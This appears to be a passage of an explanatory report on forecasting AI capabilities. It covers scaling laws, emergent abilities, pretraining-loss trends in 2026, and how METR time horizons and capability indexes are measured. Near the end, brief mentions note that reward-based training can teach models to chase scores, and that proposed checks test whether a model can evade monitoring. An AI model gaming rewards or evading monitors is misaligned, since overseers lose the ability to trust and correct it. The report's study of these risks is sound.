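In the two-step route, developers first predict a model's task loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct answers, and then convert that loss into a score. The task loss can fall steadily while the score is still close to zero, so small models that fail the test can provide useful data.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) applies this method to individual benchmarks. The researchers predicted the scores of two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, from a "ladder" of small models that took 1% as much compute to train. The predictions were least accurate on tasks where scores fluctuated between stages of training. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested predictions on one model trained with eight times the compute of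 the largest run used to fit the curves. The model's loss on the answers and its benchmark score both matched the predicted curves.

The second step can greatly magnify errors made in the first. Take the losses in the earlier example as task losses, and suppose that accuracy depends on them as follows:

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(40(L − 0.82)))

This is an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% when the loss is 0.82. The number 40 makes it steep.

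| Compute relative to the smallest run | Loss | Accuracy | Predicted accuracy if the loss prediction is off by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.07% | 0.03% to 0.17% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 4% | 2% to 8% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 50% | 31% to 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.756 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The loss falls smoothly, but the score goes from near 0% to about 4% and then to 50%. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or a result of the scoring method, but the jumps make forecasting difficult either way. At a loss of 0.82, an error of 0.02 is 2.4%, about the average error of the Chinchilla formula in *Skaling*. An error of that size could put the predicted score anywhere from 31% to 69%. With the best formula's error of 0.60%, the range would be about 45% to 55%.

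The forecaster also has to estimate the S-shaped curve, possibly from models that score no more than 4%. Even if the predicted loss were exactly right, placing the curve's midpoint at a loss of 0.80 instead of 0.82 would lower the predicted score from 50% to 31%.

Krajewski and colleagues found this weakness when they compared methods on their own models. The direct fit missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step route missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the larger misses to errors in the first step that grow in the second. They also point out that it isn't obvious which loss to use for tasks such as coding, where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list. The direct fit, however, needs small models that already score above chance.

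### Comparing many public models

Both of these methods require someone to train a series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided that cost by using about 100 models that already existed. Different developers get different results from the same compute, so a single curve through all the models would fit badly. The researchers assumed instead that models have a few underlying capabilities, and that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into them:

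S ≈ θ log C + ν

S stands for a model's underlying capabilities, and θ and ν are constants that differ between model families. An S-shaped curve, the same for all families, then turns S into a score on the benchmark of interest.

To estimate S, the researchers looked for patterns in the scores of 77 base models on common benchmarks. A single number explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three numbers explained about 97%. They then fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They also accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from that of much weaker models.

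Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before many of the models later used to test them existed. By September they had tested the formulas on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable open models at the time, and the predictions held up well. This is stronger evidence than a test on old data, because the researchers could not have adjusted the formulas to fit the new results.

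But much of this success consists of predicting a model's score on one test from its scores on common benchmarks, which are available only after the model is trained. To predict an untrained model's abilities, a forecaster has to know how much compute its training will use and assume that its developer will be as efficient as before.

| Method | What it needs | What outsiders can do without inside data |
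|---|---|---|
| Direct fit | Compute and test scores for a series of models trained in the same way | Train small models or reuse published runs |
| Two-step route | The same, plus each model's loss on the correct answers | The same, using open models |
| Observational scaling law | Scores of many models on several benchmarks, and compute for some families | Run it in full on public models, including closed ones with published scores |

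Outsiders usually lack the compute figure for a leading company's next model, as they did for most of the closed models in Costa's audit. The developer has that figure, the small runs and the data mixture, so it can use all three methods.

### How many tasks follow a predictable trend

Successful predictions on selected benchmarks don't show how often the methods work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, moved up and down, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to be useful.

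The trend on a given task could also change with the experiment. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as model design and the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a reading test, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a wider range of models showed one. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

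These results are compatible with Apple's. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks, held the training method fixed and excluded runs close to chance. They found that extrapolation becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task. The 39% figure comes from one collection of models, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. Still, a developer can't assume that a new task will follow a predictable curve. Before trusting a prediction for the full-sized model, it would be sensible to test whether the smaller runs predict the largest of the small runs.

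### Using more information than the average loss

Two studies from 2026 try to improve the predictions by looking at individual tokens. The usual loss is an average over all the text, so two models can have the same loss but be good at predicting different things.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network trained on records of 144 public training runs, for models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network takes a model's test scores from the first 20% of its training and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the formula had the advantage of being given the true future loss.

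The network also predicted unfamiliar models better than the formula did, including some with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. The formula's errors on these models were around four times as large as on familiar ones. The network's uncertainty estimates were reasonable, with 77.6% of results falling inside ranges meant to contain 80%. But it needs data from the first fifth of the training run, so a developer could use it to decide whether to continue a run, and not whether to start one. Anyone can train the network on public data, but only a closed model's developer has the early scores and token probabilities the network needs to predict that model's results.

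*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict each step of worked solutions written by experts or stronger models. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the right next step when it sees the solution so far. The researchers calculated 80 such measures and combined them to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning benchmarks. On benchmarks they had not used to choose the combination, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 when they ranked models by loss on general web text. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

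Predicting which model will be best is easier than predicting its score. But in a separate test, the researchers used these measures to extrapolate scores from early in a training run to 18 times more compute, with about half the error of existing methods. Like the neural network, this method works only once training has started.

### Predicting abilities after further training

Most of these studies predict the abilities of base models. This was less of a limitation for GPT-4, whose base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, according to OpenAI. Post-training now changes a model's abilities much more.

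In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how good a model can become after post-training, given the compute used to train its base model. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of open models on six benchmarks. For each level of compute, they estimated a capability boundary, a score that 98% of the models should not exceed. For 10^24 FLOP, the boundary was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

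They drew the boundaries from older models and checked them against models released over the next few months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, which means developers were getting higher scores from the same compute, so an old boundary would have been too low.

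This stability is encouraging, but the researchers only compared models within the range of compute that the older models had covered, so they did not test predictions for larger ones. A baseline that ignored compute had an average coverage error of 3.6 points, against 2.2 for the fitted curves, so part of the apparent accuracy comes from how little the boundaries moved in a few months. Base models were close to the boundary on a test of knowledge but far from it in mathematics and instruction following, where a prediction based on pretraining alone would miss much of what the finished model can do.

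### A forecast of agent benchmarks

In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used only public information to predict how the best agents would score in January 2026, a date that has now passed. The paper first compared six methods on 38 existing models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict a general capability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark result. Its typical error was 8 percentage points, compared with 12 for predicting the benchmark result directly from compute. Release date may work better because it also reflects improvements in training methods.

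The actual forecast used the second-best method, which had a typical error of 9.5 points. This method's capability score is a chatbot rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and nearly every leading public model has one. The forecast included separate predictions for agents in a simple scaffold and for agents with the best reported elicitation. The AI Digest survey covered the same benchmarks at about the same time.

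| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best elicitation | AI Digest median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

With the best elicitation, the statistical forecasts were slightly closer to the actual results than the survey's medians on both benchmarks. The RE-Bench forecast was much too low, but Pimpale and colleagues had based it on tests with little elicitation and warned that it might be too cautious.

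The forecast for simple scaffolds was almost 23 points too low. Claude Opus 4.5 is the model that scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*). The blogger Simon Willison lists it at 76.8% in a February 2026 comparison that gave every model the same basic command-line tool. When the researchers made their forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. They expected a large gap to persist, but a year later elaborate scaffolds added only about four points.

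They also forecast when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. With the best elicitation, they estimated March 2026, and an online leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. With simple scaffolds, they estimated January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with a simple agent by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

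Progress on Cybench was also faster than expected. The researchers' best guess for when a model would reach 90% was December 2026, and the earliest date in their 95% range was April 2026. According to *Cybench*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's test results, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran from the benchmark's 40.

Pimpale and colleagues had anticipated a likely reason for such errors. They had fitted their curves almost entirely to models that had improved through larger pretraining runs, and OpenAI had just introduced its reasoning model o1. They wrote that if reasoning models spread, progress could be faster than even their forecasts that assumed the best elicitation.

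## Why do important abilities still arrive unforeseen?

Even a perfect prediction of a model's loss would leave its developer unsure what the model could do. The loss is an average over many tokens, most of which require no special ability. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and that a new model gives the right token a probability of 37% in those places, up from 0.7%. That is a large improvement in reasoning, but because those tokens are so rare, reducing their loss from about 5 to 1 lowers the average by only about 0.004, which is too little for the developer to notice.

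Forecasters can look for an ability directly if they have thought of it and built a test. Even then, scores can stay near zero for several generations of models before rising quickly.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper collected dozens of examples. In simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute to make the same jump.

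Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^10. As p rises, p^10 stays tiny until p is fairly high, then climbs steeply.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
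|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

An ability can seem to appear suddenly when a test accepts only perfect answers, even if models have been improving steadily. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. Using larger test sets, they also found that the small models had been getting a few answers right.

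This explains many of the jumps, but they are still a problem for forecasters because people often care about the all-or-nothing score. One wrong step makes a proof invalid, and a program that attacks a computer either works or doesn't. A score that gives partial credit also has to suit the task, so someone must already know which task to watch.

Later work found jumps that gentler scoring did not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes on the same data and compared them at equal loss. Models with the same loss scored about the same whatever their size. On some tests, including MMLU and school mathematics problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, and then rose. The pattern on multiple-choice questions persisted when the researchers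 used scores that give partial credit for leaning toward the right answer. (Their figure of 2.2 isn't comparable with OpenAI's losses, which come from different text.)

Developers can predict when their models will reach a given loss, so knowing a loss threshold in advance would be very useful for forecasting. But researchers normally find the threshold by training a model that crosses it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) partly solved this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the jump in performance appear at a smaller scale, and in some cases they could predict the jump for models with up to four times more compute. The method still requires a known task, and a fourfold increase in compute is small in this field.

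### OpenAI's record of its own loss

The loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026 is the best public evidence on this problem from a leading developer. In it, Pachocki matches levels of log-perplexity on the company's code with abilities its models turned out to have. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, each level can be converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct next token.

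| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | What became possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Useful reasoning in writing, which led to reasoning models |
| about 0.76 | 47% | A later model that Pachocki does not name | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Future models | Unknown |

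Knowing in 2023 that the typical probability would rise from 40% to 47% would not have let anyone predict that models would start solving open problems in mathematics. The results surprised even OpenAI's staff, who had been testing their models on such problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

He adds that OpenAI may not yet be testing for the abilities he expects in the 0.68 to 0.70 window. He is extrapolating from a few cases in which a reduction in loss brought large new abilities, and he infers that the next reduction probably will too. He may be right, but these cases don't show how much of each advance came from the lower loss. As thezvi points out, almost everything about these models was improving over the same years, so loss and mathematical ability would have improved together even if they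 were only weakly connected.

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure. Developers train and test on different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses advances made after pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the floor, the part of the loss that no model could remove.

How to interpret the next window depends heavily on the loss floor, which is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of what is left to learn if the floor were 0.60 (0.07 of the remaining 0.16), but only 15% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects progress in loss to look slower near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability, which would make the curve least informative about ability when the stakes are highest.

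Even the choice of text can mislead. OpenAI left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of this comparison because their training data made their predictions of code a poor guide to their general ability.

### The sharp fall in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss has also stopped following its old trend. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of the 13 published models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. Thirteen points are too few to fix that ratio precisely, and the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026) reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

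Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. A forecast that assumed the old rate would therefore put the change more than two years too late.

Which rate to use depends on why the loss fell. OpenAI mostly credits long-term investment in research and computing power, and to a smaller extent automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) develops the investment explanation, suggesting that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but considers this the leading explanation and criticizes METR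 for leaving it out.

Reports from the earlier period fit this account. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written in late 2024, relays press reports that large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, had reportedly improved far less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

If a backlog caused the fall, the fast rate should end once OpenAI has used it up, and the average since 2022, a little over 0.04 a year, may be a better guide. At that rate, falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take well over a year. If automation becomes the main cause, the fast rate could continue or increase. Pachocki thinks it conceivable that AI will bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics, though he concedes that pretraining depends more on experiments than mathematics does.

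The shape of the curve may also be partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, raised this concern, and that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out text. thezvi doubts the objection but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for the change.

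Suppose a file of code contains 300 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model has an average loss of 0.91 per token, for a total loss of 273. If the new tokenizer divides the file into 285 longer tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, its loss per token becomes 273/285, or 0.958. The model would look worse by 0.048, which is more than two years of progress at the old rate. Such a change could have hidden real improvement before 2026 and made the later acceleration look larger, but it couldn't have caused a fall in loss that began long after the switch.

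Data from other companies make a pure artefact less likely. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The backlog explanation would predict that difference. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

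Models can be compared directly when companies cooperate. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring loss per byte of text in future, so that results would not depend on the tokenizer.

### Ability that the loss does not register

Reasoning training has caused some of the largest surprises, and it happens after developers measure pretraining loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's private capability index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

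| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both reasoning models. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

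Giving a model more computing time can also reveal abilities that a test missed. If a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution, 100 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give it more than 99%. A tester who allowed one attempt would record an ability close to zero, although the same model would almost always succeed if allowed 500. A real model may repeat the same mistake, so its attempts are not fully independent and the gains are usually smaller. Tools and scaffolds can also reveal hidden ability, as a better scaffold did for GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws.

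Developers can also pass abilities from one model to another. Understanding AI cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it private and used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, anyone predicting Sonnet's abilities from its own size and compute would have missed an important factor, the training data from Opus.

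In late 2024, someone who relied on the disappointing pretraining runs would have expected slow progress just as reasoning models were about to speed it up. The reverse seems to have happened in 2026, when Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index accelerated as OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. Three METR researchers offer a possible explanation in a preliminary note. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which is roughly how much they gain from thinking at length, and that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from this skill in some years and from pretraining in others.

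Another possibility is that capability indexes miss new abilities because they consist of existing tests. Pachocki argues that lower loss brings abilities outside those tests. For example, a model could begin to solve open mathematics problems without gaining unusually many points on an index made up mostly of older questions. The public data don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Pachocki's proposal for shared limits

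Since nobody can predict which abilities will come next, Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example he gives is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He also calls for shared standards for testing the models in the next window by the time anyone first uses them.

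Such a limit is attractive because it doesn't require forecasting any particular ability. A developer can predict a model's loss in advance and would know roughly when it was approaching the limit. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A cap on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to IT之家, he also warns that developers could manipulate the measure once it became a target, and that a cap on pretraining could push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores.

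Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability indexes measured after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan differ mainly over how heavily to rely on loss. Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using loss alone. A capability index has the opposite weakness, because it measures only abilities that someone has thought to test.

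### Whether progress has accelerated

A forecaster can ignore causes and extend the trend in scores, but this works only while the trend holds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether it had held on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

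The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, meaning constant progress. Another used one line for reasoning models and a separate one for the rest. Others bent upward at different speeds, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. To compare the curves, the researchers fitted each one to the models released up to some date, predicted the later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months.

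Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, and across those three the pair of separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

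The three measures that accelerated draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers. The timing of the change is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024.

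Epoch AI reports that the best ECI scores rise by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. A forecaster in September 2024 who extended the older rate for two years would have expected a gain of 12 points, while the newer rate implies 28. Better curve-fitting would not have helped much, because the pair of lines that best fits this break could not be found without scores from several reasoning models, which did not exist yet.

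The study also doesn't settle which curve to use now. Several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well as the pair of lines on individual measures, and curves that nearly match over six months can diverge widely later. For example, steady growth of 14t points after t years and accelerating growth of 14t + 3t² differ by 0.75 points after six months and by 27 points after three years. The six-month difference is far too small to detect when the 90% interval for a single model, o1-mini, runs from about 133 to 138. A three-year forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve, and forecasters should show the results of several.

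An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. An analysis added in 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) separates the ECI by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company led the industry after its single speedup.

nostalgebraist therefore suspects that the roughly twofold acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, which thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR as attributing mostly to AI doing AI research, may really be the effect of large-scale reasoning training arriving a year late. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A late arrival would give Anthropic a steeper but still straight line, whereas research that AI increasingly speeds up could keep bending the line upward.

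## Why is it hard to measure what a finished model can do?

Deciding between two explanations like these takes accurate measurements, and the strongest models are the hardest to measure. Testers can give a finished model any task they like, but the result can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The test may have too few hard tasks, some of its questions may be faulty or may have appeared in the model's training data, or the testers may have spent too little on testing. Forecasters then look too cautious if the test overstates the model's ability, or too optimistic if it understates it.

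### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in 2 hours and another in 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on estimates, mostly from experts.

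Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model several times on each task in the main set. Every attempt passes or fails. METR then fits this curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t hours, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, this is an S-shaped (logistic) curve. A computer finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which p equals 0.8:

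80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a β of about 0.6. At those values, the model should complete about 91% of 15-minute tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. Success falls so gradually as tasks get longer that the two horizons differ by a factor of ten. Nobody can therefore check a prediction of "a 10-hour horizon" without knowing which success rate the forecaster meant.

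### Too few hard tasks

To locate the 50% point, testers need tasks that the model usually completes and longer ones that it usually fails. METR has few of the longer kind. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR (2026) counts 31 that take people at least 8 hours, up from 14. None takes more than 30 hours. By February, METR (2026) was describing the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

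*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. A rough calculation shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose a model completes half of 31 tasks that each take 12 hours. With so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. On a curve with a β of 0.6, those rates correspond to horizons of about 3.5 and 40 hours. The real calculation also uses shorter tasks, but they provide little information about where a strong model begins to fail.

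METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Most of that interval overlaps with the one for Opus 4.6. Because "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound, it can show that a prediction was too low but not that one was too high.

Thin coverage also affected weaker models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model completed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. It completed none of those lasting two to four hours, and those few failures lowered the whole curve.

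The psychologist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people exaggerate the problem, because Mythos exhausted METR's tasks only at the arbitrary level of 50% success and plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. The suite does have many tasks near such a model's 80% horizon, but the 80% figure depends more on the choice of curve than the 50% figure does. Very high success rates are harder to measure. METR says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

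### How the analysis changes the result

METR's note recalculates the horizon of Opus 4.6 under several assumptions that would also have been reasonable.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
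| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on short tasks unexpectedly shorten Opus 4.6's 50% horizon because of the standard curve's shape. On that curve, a strong model passes nearly every very short task. When Opus 4.6 fails a few, the whole fitted curve has to be shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls and the 80% horizon almost doubles. Other curve shapes reduce the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

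The corrections for task length address errors in estimating how long tasks take. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest therefore probably include some whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that complete them. The size of the effect is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction in these horizons between 0% and 60%.

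Most of these changes lower the 50% horizon, so the published figures for the strongest models may be too high, which would make forecasters look too cautious. But METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which lowers the published figures. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours. ErnestScribbler found that including such attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

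Measured task lengths also depend on who is timed. METR concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed, so timing them instead would shorten every measured task length and time horizon. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the group very small and biased. An error that was constant across tasks would not distort measured growth from one model to the next, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it was constant. If stronger people did the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and progress would look slower than it was.

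### METR's harder tasks of November 2026

In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of longer tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues report 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The new tasks make it possible to check predictions above 16 hours, a range METR had called unreliable in May.

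At that pace, it would take models about seven months to outgrow tasks four times as long as today's best horizon. Timing two people on each of 40 such tasks, at roughly 100 hours per person per task, would take about 8,000 hours of skilled work and cost about $1.2 million at $150 an hour. Human times are also becoming less useful as a scale, because models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks.

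METR also tried tasks that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks too, but there is no figure for these tasks comparable to the 27 hours.

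The 27-hour figure therefore applies only to work with checkable answers. AI research in general also involves choosing what to study, so anyone who used the figure to grade a prediction about it would probably overestimate the models and make the forecaster look too cautious. Test results also may not carry over to ordinary work.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A capability index depends less on any single set of tasks, but it needs assumptions of its own. Epoch AI builds the ECI from a formula much like METR's:

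expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Adding 10 to every C and D would leave the expected scores unchanged, so only differences in the index are meaningful.

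An invented example shows how this method can compare models that have no test in common.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% |

Let α be 1 for both tests. On the easy test, B's 88% puts it 2 units above A. On the hard test, B's 12% puts it 2 units below C. So C is 4 units above A, although no one gave A and C the same test.

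Suppose B's testers used a poor scaffold on the hard test, and B should have scored 27%. B would then be only 1 unit below C, and C would be 3 units above A. The badly run test of B made C look stronger than it was, so anyone who had correctly predicted C's 3-unit lead over A would have looked too cautious.

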